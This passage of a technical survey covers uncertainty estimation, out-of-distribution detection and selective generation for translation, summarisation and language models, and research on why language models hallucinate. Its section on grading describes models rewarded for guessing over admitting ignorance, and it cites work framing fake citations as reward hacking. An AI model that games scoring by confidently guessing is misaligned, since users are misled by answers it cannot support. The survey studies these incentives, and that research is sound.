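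Comparing the wording of several translations is less effective. *Wat zei je?* (2020) used differences in wording to measure translation models' uncertainty on sentences in a third language. When Malinin and Gales adapted this measure to their ensemble, its AUROC on French inputs was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. If the models all copy the input, their outputs have the same wording, so the measure shows no uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) instead uses distances between a model's internal representations of texts.

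### Why speech was different

In speech recognition, total uncertainty did well on both tasks. Malinin and Gales give three reasons. A recording contains information about the speaker, language, background noise and microphone as well as the words, so there is more evidence when a recording is unusual. Each recording has only one correct transcript, so the models are normally very confident, and a rise in uncertainty stands out. A speech model also cannot copy its input, because the input is sound and the output is text.

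The ensemble also made many more errors on unfamiliar recordings. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct transcript, was 4.2% on test-clean, 11.3% on test-other and 50.4% on the meetings. A detector that rejected the meetings would have removed many errors.

The translation models sometimes did better on unfamiliar text. Malinin and Gales treated medical summaries as out-of-distribution, but the English-to-German ensemble scored 32.1 BLEU on them and 30.1 on news. The English-to-French ensemble scored 52.7 and 46.5. BLEU scores from different test sets are not strictly comparable, but the ensembles also assigned higher probabilities to the medical reference translations than to the news ones. Rejecting the medical text as unfamiliar would have discarded translations that were probably at least as good as those of the news.

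### The trouble with word overlap

The lower error-detection figures for translation may be partly due to BLEU, which measures quality by overlap in wording with a reference translation. Suppose the reference for "The meeting starts at noon" is "Die Sitzung beginnt um zwölf Uhr". "Das Treffen fängt mittags an" means the same but shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. "Die Sitzung beginnt um zehn Uhr" puts the meeting at ten o'clock but shares five of six words, and it scores about 54 out of 100.

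If an ensemble is rightly confident in the first translation, the rejection ratio counts this as a failure to detect an error. Malinin and Gales think this lowered the results for translation and recommend comparing uncertainty with human judgements instead. The bias could also raise some scores, because common wording is more likely both to match a reference and to have a high probability. Total uncertainty may therefore predict BLEU partly by detecting unusual phrasing. Without human ratings, it is hard to say how much of the 45.8% reflects real translation errors.

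The distribution of errors also matters. Between 55% and 75% of the LibriSpeech transcripts had word error rates of 10% or less, and a few had far higher ones, so replacing those few removed much of the total error. BLEU scores were spread much more evenly, so even a perfect ranking of the translations improved the average only slightly faster than a random one.

### The Shifts benchmark

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, extended the comparison to large datasets from the Russian technology company Yandex. Like Guérin and colleagues, they distinguish the familiarity of an input from the correctness of the output, so they mainly score models on both the accuracy of their predictions and whether their uncertainty is highest where they make errors. However, a more accurate model can score better even if its uncertainty is no more informative.

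The same reversal occurred in the weather task, which has no text to copy. An ensemble of ten models was trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and April. Its accuracy at predicting cloud and precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7% on shifted test data from snowy and polar climates between May and July. Confidence, a measure of total uncertainty, was slightly better than reverse mutual information at identifying acceptable predictions (58.2% against 56.9% on a measure that combines precision and recall). It was worse at detecting the shifted data, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.84. Copying is therefore not the only cause of the reversal, although the difference in error detection was small here.

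The translation task used three English-to-Russian models trained mainly on formal text, with Reddit posts full of slang and spelling mistakes as the shifted data. BLEU fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit, and total uncertainty detected the Reddit posts with an AUROC of 0.80. Total uncertainty can evidently work when the shifted input is unusual English rather than another language. Malinin and colleagues did not report knowledge uncertainty for this task, so the result does not show whether disagreement between the models would have detected the posts better.

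The third task was to predict the paths of vehicles. The training data came from Moscow without rain or snow, and the shifted test data came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The models made larger errors in the new cities, but their uncertainty barely distinguished those cities from Moscow (AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53). Yet the same uncertainty predicted errors well. For one ensemble of five models, replacing the most uncertain predictions first gave an area of 10.6 under the error curve, compared with about 33 for random replacement. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that a new city hardly stands out.

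*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) extended the benchmark with brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and data on the power consumption of cargo ships. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) used the benchmark's driving data to test a new way of detecting distribution shift.

### Tests on large language models

Recent studies of large language models have made parts of this comparison. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested twelve uncertainty scores on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chatbot. They used two standard question-answering datasets as familiar data and ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, as unfamiliar data. They measured rejection ratios within each dataset but did not test whether the scores could tell the datasets apart.

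Wang and colleagues conclude that scores based on token probabilities work best on familiar questions, and that scores based on the density of the model's internal representations do well on unfamiliar ones. The second conclusion depends heavily on who judges the answers. When the language model Gemma graded the ALCUNA answers, a density score had a rejection ratio of 0.41, compared with −0.13 for mean token entropy. When students graded a sample, the density score had 0.33 and mean token entropy had 0.71, the highest of all twelve scores. Wang and colleagues had relied mainly on Gemma because its grades seemed close to the students'. The prompt also allowed the model to answer "I don't know" to ALCUNA questions, which they counted as an answer of the highest quality. The ratios therefore partly measure whether the model was less uncertain when it admitted ignorance.

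Their design also doesn't separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty the way an ensemble does. They assigned data uncertainty to the familiar datasets and knowledge uncertainty to ALCUNA, although most of the scores could reflect either.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests whether disagreement between models helps find errors. The researchers pooled several datasets and selected the 5% of answers with the lowest data uncertainty. Among these confident answers, models disagreed significantly more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. The difference shrank as data uncertainty rose. This resembles the result for copied English sentences, where total uncertainty was low and disagreement was more informative.

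Disagreement may also reflect a text's difficulty, not just its unfamiliarity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them. As models grew, disagreement shrank more slowly on difficult tokens, which therefore made up a growing share of it. None of the three studies tested one set of scores on both errors and foreign inputs, so they don't show whether the reversal persists in large language models. The original copying failure may be less relevant to a chatbot trained on both French and German.

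## Deciding when to generate a summary or translation

The internal activity of a single model may be enough to show that a text is unfamiliar, without the several models that an ensemble needs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues used that activity to build a detector that was nearly perfect on some kinds of text. The detector could also predict the quality of summaries and translations when they mixed several kinds of text together, but it was almost useless at this among ordinary news articles.

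The models are from 2020 to 2022 and each did one task, so the results are dated. Later researchers got worse results when they tried the same distances on general-purpose language models.

### Distances between hidden states

In the models that Ren and colleagues used, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. For every token, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Averaging the encoder's final hidden states $h_1, \ldots, h_L$ over the $L$ tokens of an input gives one list for the whole text:

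$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i.$$

Ren and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to these averages for the training texts. It has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The Mahalanobis detector for images uses the same distance, but here the distance is measured from a single average because the texts have no class labels. The distance adjusts for the usual variation in $z$. For example, if $z$ contains two unrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the distance if it is in the first number and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ if it is in the second.

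A text may also be far from the average because it would be unusual in any collection. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, which describes a broad background corpus of web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

A high relative distance means that the text resembles general web text more than the training data. The density of a Gaussian is proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{MD}/2}$, so the relative distance is, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of the background density divided by the training density. Li and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that a detector needs such a ratio. Here, web text stands in for the unknown out-of-distribution data.

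An output distance also uses the decoder's hidden states. Its familiar Gaussian describes the human-written summaries or translations in the training data, and its background Gaussian describes outputs that the model produced from web text. Those outputs may contain errors typical of a model working on unfamiliar text, which would increase the contrast between the two Gaussians.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

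For summarisation, the team fine-tuned PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC News articles with very short summaries. They tested it on CNN and Daily Mail articles, Newsroom (articles from 38 publishers), personal stories from Reddit, forum discussions and SAMSum (chat dialogues). The table gives the AUROC for telling each collection apart from new BBC articles.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
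|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. Copying may be part of the reason, as it was for the translation ensembles. Ren and colleagues show three CNN and Daily Mail summaries that their method predicted to be good, and each repeats at least one sentence of its article almost word for word.

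For translation, the team trained an English-to-French model on data from WMT15, a 2015 translation competition. The relative input distance had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on Reddit comments, the Koran, film subtitles and texts about information technology. Perplexity had an AUROC below 0.4 on the film subtitles and on the information technology, medical and legal texts.

### Do the distances predict quality?

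Crowd workers rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each summary, and the researchers took the median. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between these median ratings and each score.

Kendall's correlation compares summaries two at a time. A pair is concordant if the summary with the better score also has the better rating, and discordant if the order is reversed. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and ignoring ties,

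$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A score with a correlation of 0.256 puts about 63% of pairs of summaries in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.015 puts about 51% in the right order.

In the next table, a positive number means that lower perplexity or distance goes with better ratings. The entailment score is a separate model's estimate of whether the article supports the summary, and higher is better.

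| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Relative input distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |

The input distance had almost no correlation with the ratings on familiar BBC articles. The correlation was little stronger within the unfamiliar collections, including the chats, which the distance had detected almost perfectly. Across all four collections combined, however, the distance correlated with the ratings more strongly than perplexity did.

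One hundred ratings per collection is a small number. If a score is unrelated to the ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of $\tau$ for $n$ summaries is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.068 for 100 summaries and 0.033 for 400. A correlation within one collection therefore has to be about 0.13 from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. Perplexity's 0.256 on BBC articles passes easily. The input distance's 0.015 doesn't, although the data cannot rule out a true value as high as 0.15. The gap between the two is about 2.5 standard errors if one treats them as independent estimates.

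Perplexity's correlation with quality appears to fall from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chats, but the difference is only just significant. The same trend appeared in translation, where the samples were ten times larger. Translation quality was measured with BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and whose scores match human judgments better than word overlap does. Its correlation with perplexity was 0.309 on held-out familiar sentences and about 0.22 on four of the more specialised collections. Reddit comments were an exception, at 0.341.

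The input distance was more informative for translation than for summaries, but its correlation with BLEURT was still weak, at 0.147 on familiar sentences, −0.071 on the Koran and 0.195 overall.

### Why pooling raises the correlation

The summaries' average quality differs between collections. The mean rating was 3.5 for summaries of BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats. A score that reflects which collection a text came from will therefore rank many pairs correctly, even if it doesn't separate good summaries of chats from bad ones.

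In an extreme case, there are 100 news articles and 100 chats, and every news summary is better than every chat summary. A score separates the chats from the articles perfectly but is otherwise random. It orders all 10,000 pairs of one article and one chat correctly, but does no better than chance on the 9,900 pairs within a collection. The pooled correlation is therefore about 0.5, and the correlation within each collection is zero.

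The effect of pooling on the real data can be estimated in the same way. The 400 rated summaries form 79,800 pairs, and in 19,800 of these, or 24.8%, both summaries come from the same collection. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau_{\text{pooled}} = 0.248\,\tau_{\text{within}} + 0.752\,\tau_{\text{between}}.$$

The input distance's four within-collection correlations average 0.033. They contribute only 0.008 to its pooled correlation of 0.336, and pairs drawn from different collections account for the rest. Within-collection correlations likewise contribute only 0.037 of perplexity's pooled 0.300. The output distance predicts better than the input distance within every collection, perhaps because a bad summary often looks unlike a human-written one. But about seven-eighths of the output distance's pooled correlation also comes from differences between collections.

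*Rainproof* (2022), which proposes other detectors for text generators, reports a similar result. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance and BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity to a reference, was −0.20 across familiar and foreign texts together, so more distant texts tended to have worse outputs. It was −0.02 among the familiar texts and 0.00 among the foreign ones. With BLEU as the measure of quality, the correlation across all the texts was only −0.04.

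A pooled correlation can still be useful. If people give a news summariser their chats, refusing the chats will improve the average summary, but the size of the benefit depends on how common chats are. In the extreme case above, changing the mixture to 180 news articles and 20 chats reduces the pooled correlation from 0.5 to 0.18, although the score is no worse. Ren and colleagues used equal numbers from each collection, so BBC articles made up only a quarter of the summaries. A service with mostly familiar inputs would gain less.

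A better detector can be a worse predictor of quality. The team trained a simple classifier to separate the hidden states of BBC articles from those of web pages. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative input distance. But its pooled correlation with the ratings was 0.233, compared with 0.336 for the relative distance. The classifier gave news from other publishers much the same scores as chats and Reddit stories, whereas the relative distance placed that news between BBC articles and the chats and stories. The in-between scores are better for predicting quality because the model summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles nearly as well as BBC ones.

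### Abstaining on the worst outputs

Selective generation means producing an output only when its predicted quality is high enough. A company could do this by hiding a summary or by switching off the summary button for a page.

The quality-versus-abstention curve shows how well a score supports this decision. At each abstention rate, an evaluator removes that share of outputs, starting with the worst-scoring ones, and plots the average quality of the rest. Suppose five summaries have quality ratings of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, an average of 3.2. At an abstention rate of 40%, using a score that ranks the summaries perfectly removes the 2 and the 1 and raises the average to 4.3. Using a score that leads to removing the 5 and the 1 raises it only to 3.3. The rejection curve that Malinin and Gales used for ensembles is similar, except that it replaces the rejected outputs with correct ones.

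The distance did better than perplexity at nearly every abstention rate for summaries, but for translations it did better only when the system abstained on more than 65% of sentences. This suggests that the distance is good at finding the most out-of-distribution texts but poor at ranking the others.

Ren and colleagues therefore combined the two. They regard perplexity as a measure of data uncertainty and distance as a measure of knowledge uncertainty. Because the raw numbers are on different scales, they replaced each with its percentile rank and added the ranks:

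$$S(x) = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{distance}}(x).$$

A summary with higher perplexity than 20% of the others and a higher distance than 90% of them has a combined score of 110 out of 200. The team also trained a linear regression on a random tenth of the data to predict quality from perplexity and both distances.

With all datasets pooled, the combined score that uses the output distance had a correlation of 0.415 with human ratings of summaries, and the regression had 0.422, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.381 for the entailment model. For translation, the best combination had a correlation of 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity and 0.336 for COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations. The area under the quality-versus-abstention curve was about 5% higher than with perplexity for summaries and 3% higher for translations.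 The gains are modest, but the scores need hardly any extra computation.

Pooling accounts for much, but not all, of this improvement. On CNN and Daily Mail articles alone, the combined score had a correlation of 0.350, compared with 0.186 for perplexity and 0.177 for the output distance. On BBC articles, the combined score had a correlation of 0.250, slightly less than perplexity's 0.256, so a developer whose users submit only familiar text would gain nothing from adding the distance.

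The combined score can catch very poor summaries, as two examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles show. One article was about a man who fled from police into a creek, and the other was about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. In both cases, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." Both summaries received the lowest possible rating, and their combined scores were among the three worst in this collection.

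The method made most of its other rejections by distinguishing between collections. As the abstention rate increased, it removed chats and Reddit stories first and kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it had discarded more than 30% of the total. Percentile ranks also depend on the mixture of inputs used to compute them, and the regression's training data included examples from the foreign collections. A developer would need a representative sample of future inputs to reproduce either score. The conformal methods described later aim to guarantee a particular error rate among the outputs they keep, but this method does not.

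### Legal texts that no score flagged

The translation results also include foreign texts that were better left alone. BLEURT scores here range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Source of the English text | AUROC of relative input distance | Average BLEURT of translations |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out familiar sentences | n/a | 0.674 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News from a 2014 test set | 0.798 | 0.731 |
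| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Film subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |

Legal texts counted as OOD because they came from a different collection, but none of the nine scores could detect them (AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511). Every method therefore failed by the usual standard of OOD detection. However, the model translated the legal texts better than any other collection, including the familiar one, so accepting them was the right decision for someone who wanted good translations.

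Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary. About 48.8% of the distinct words in a sample of legal sentences also appeared in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out training sentences. By this measure, the legal texts were about as familiar as the held-out sentences, so the error may be in labeling them "out-of-distribution".

That explanation does not work for the 2014 news. Its vocabulary overlap was lower (39.0%), and the distance detected it fairly well. Yet its translations had a higher average BLEURT score than those of the familiar sentences, though their BLEU score was slightly lower (39.8 against 41.8).

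### Tests on newer language models

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three open chat models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2). The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version, both computed from the hidden states of the output, were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

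The task most similar to Ren and colleagues' work was RAGTruth, in which a model summarises an article, answers a question about a passage or describes data. Human annotators had marked every claim the source did not support. The AUROC for detecting responses with such claims was 0.27 for the plain distance and 0.29 for the relative distance. Unreliable responses therefore tended to be closer to the average than reliable ones.

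Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as every other response. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5 better than one of 0.27. The data may explain some of the difference. Depending on the model, between 57% and 67% of responses contained an unsupported claim, so a typical response was unreliable. Longer responses were also more often unreliable, and averaging over many tokens tends to bring a hidden state closer to the mean.

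Another task asked about things that do not exist, where the only good response is to say so. Llama 2 7B did this for 72 of 2,000 questions. Across the three models, the two distances had average AUROCs of 0.35 and 0.30. Good responses were so rare that they were probably far from the average response, which would make them look the most suspicious.

Adding the distance to perplexity did not help either. Agnimo and colleagues averaged the percentile ranks of the two scores, which is nearly the same as the combined score above. The average AUROC on each of the four tasks matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. One would expect this if the earlier gains came largely from mixing collections, because here each task was scored separately.

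The comparison may somewhat understate how well the distances can perform. Each Gaussian was fitted to only 1,000 examples, which is too few to estimate the covariance matrix well because a hidden state of Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested selective generation with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used eleven datasets, including XSum, SAMSum and the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and evaluated each one separately. Distances between averaged hidden states mostly had prediction rejection ratios that were close to zero or negative, so abstaining at random would have worked about as well.

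Vazhentsev and colleagues improved the method by fitting the Gaussian, which defines what counts as normal, only to tokens from responses that were correct or scored well on an automatic check. Guérin and colleagues similarly left misclassified images out of the data for their monitor. Vazhentsev and colleagues also measured the distance for each token before averaging, and trained a regression to predict quality from the distances at every layer of the network. Fitting only to good responses raised the rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the question-answering datasets.

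The resulting score measures closeness to the model's successes, so it is no longer an ordinary OOD score. Combined with the probability of the output, it did well on XSum with Llama 3.1. Its rejection ratio was 0.395, compared with −0.384 for perplexity, with quality measured by ROUGE-L, which counts overlap with a reference summary. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it did worse than perplexity (0.126 against 0.150), and the difference was larger (0.048 against 0.242) when an automatic check of factual support replaced ROUGE-L.

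This approach needs labelled examples of good and bad responses, and what it learns may not carry over to a new task. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained one version on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its rejection ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.122. Using the output's probability, which needs no training examples, gave a ratio of 0.277.

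## Language models that are wrong about familiar subjects

Refusing unfamiliar texts does not prevent bad summaries of ordinary news articles, and language models also give wrong answers to ordinary questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The question is an ordinary one, since the web contains many birthdays.

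Four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that ordinary training leads to such errors even if the training data contain no false statements and every question comes from the training distribution.

### Errors without dataset shift

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which imitates a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The mathematical part of the argument concerns base models.

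Kalai and colleagues assume that prompts come from a distribution $\mu$. Each prompt has a set of plausible responses, some valid and the rest erroneous, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training data pair prompts from $\mu$ with valid responses only, and the trained model responds to new prompts from the same $\mu$. No prompt is out of distribution, so any alarm from an OOD detector would be false. Kalai and colleagues admit that these conditions are unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when the conditions don't hold.

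### Generating a response and checking one

The argument compares generating a response with the simpler task of checking whether a given response is valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution, and the other half pair a prompt with a random erroneous response. Any language model can serve as the checker by accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of erroneous responses that any prompt has.

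Let $\text{err}_{\text{check}}$ be the share of test cases that the checker gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the share of the model's own responses that are errors. Then

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{check}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta.$$

Here $k$ is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The term $\delta$, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often responses from the model and responses from the training distribution pass the threshold.

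The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a checker can make:

- If the checker accepts an erroneous response, the model gives that response a probability above $1/K$. The model therefore generates the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test.
- If the checker rejects valid responses, the training distribution produces responses below the threshold, and a calibrated model must produce them about as often. Each valid response there has a probability of at most $1/K$, so valid responses account for at most $k/K$ of the total. The rest are errors.

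The earlier example of a model that gives all 365 dates the same probability illustrates the bound. Suppose that the training data always answer birthday questions with a date but never mention the people in the test. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $K$ is 364 and $k$ is 2. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The checker therefore rejects every date, misclassifying all the true ones and none of the false ones, so its error rate is one half. Since nothing passes the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. By the bound, at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, of the model's answers are wrong. The actual figure is 364/365, or 99.7%.

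The bound also covers models that are too simple to capture a pattern in their data. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it gets at least half of them wrong, however many such sentences it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues list dataset shift as a separate cause of error, along with false statements in the training data and problems that are too hard to compute.

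### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. A million known birthdays are no help in working out another person's. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the singleton rate $s$, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

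The singleton rate estimates how often a future question will require a fact that is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised the method behind this estimate. If 20 of the last 100 birds that a birdwatcher saw were the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. A calibrated model answers questions about missing facts roughly as often as such questions would be answered in text like the training data, and nearly all its answers are wrong.

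The model's errors concern facts that never appeared in its training data. It may have memorised the facts that appeared once, so it doesn't necessarily get those wrong.

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This omits the theorem's correction terms, which matter for small datasets. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration ($\delta = 0$).

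| Training examples | Third term of the bound | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.903 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the data and picks a random date for anyone the data doesn't cover. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so no calibrated model can do much better.

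The singleton rate is a share of mentions rather than people. If eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, two of the three people appear only once, but the rate is 0.2. The predicted error rate also depends on how often users ask each question. If they ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate will be higher, and dataset shift will be part of the reason.

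A person missing from the training data would count as an unfamiliar input under the second definition in the survey by Yang and colleagues, which treats an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it. But to apply that definition, a detector would need information about which facts the model has learned. A question about an obscure person's birthday gives little signal to detectors of unusual subjects or wording, because it reads like a question about anyone else's.

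### Calibration and abstention

A model that always responded "I don't know" would make no errors. In the birthday example, its $\delta$ would be 1, because all its responses would pass the threshold and none of the responses in the training data would, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose title can be misread as a claim about all language models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

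Base models tend to be calibrated in this weak sense because of how developers train them. If a model generated responses above the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by some constant, then rescaling so that the total is still one, would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this constant, so $\delta$ should be near zero once training has settled at a minimum.

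Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem. In the setting with arbitrary facts, 90% of the training responses to a question may give an answer and 10% may say "I don't know." A calibrated model can learn to decline at the same rate, but that rate does not depend on whether the model has learned the fact, so if it never saw the answer, it will guess the other 90% of the time.

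### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this only partly works, because developers select models by their benchmark scores and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

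Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong on average. If it declines, it gets 50 right and none wrong, but its score is five points lower.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

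They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and the penalty for an error. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The guessing model above would score $55 - 3 \times 45 = -80$, and the cautious one would keep its 50.

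### Missing knowledge or bad incentives?

Several later papers question how much the argument explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a missing fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but they call for different honest answers.

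Experimental evidence indicates that rewards affect how often models decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which favours answers that earn a higher reward. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the opposite incentive in reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only a response with the right number earns a reward, so declining earns nothing. This evidence concerns the rewards used in training, and it is harder to show that public leaderboards lead developers to train models that guess.

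A model can also give a wrong answer without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, where models repeat common human misconceptions. A model may assign a misconception a high probability because it is common in the training data, and then no reasonable penalty will make the model abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge such errors but leave them out of the formal argument. The same paper warns that automatic grading can mark a valid answer as an error if it is missing from the list of accepted answers.

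Another criticism applies mainly to the 2023 theorem. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the theorem does not include prompts and defines truth only by the training distribution. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia could not contain it. The 2025 version includes prompts and allows valid responses that never occur in the training distribution.

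### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The statistical argument does not explain how a particular model answers one question and declines another. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this in 2025 in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, and traced how these strengthen or suppress one another.

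When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and declined to answer. Refusal is the default because the format of a chat with an assistant is enough to activate a group of features that promote it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the refusal features, and it answered "Basketball".

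The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model's response sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The same mechanism can produce an error when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name probably switched off the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

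The known-name features are, in effect, a familiarity detector inside the model. The detector was correct about Karpathy, whose name is familiar. The error came from treating a familiar name as evidence that the model could correctly answer a question about that person.

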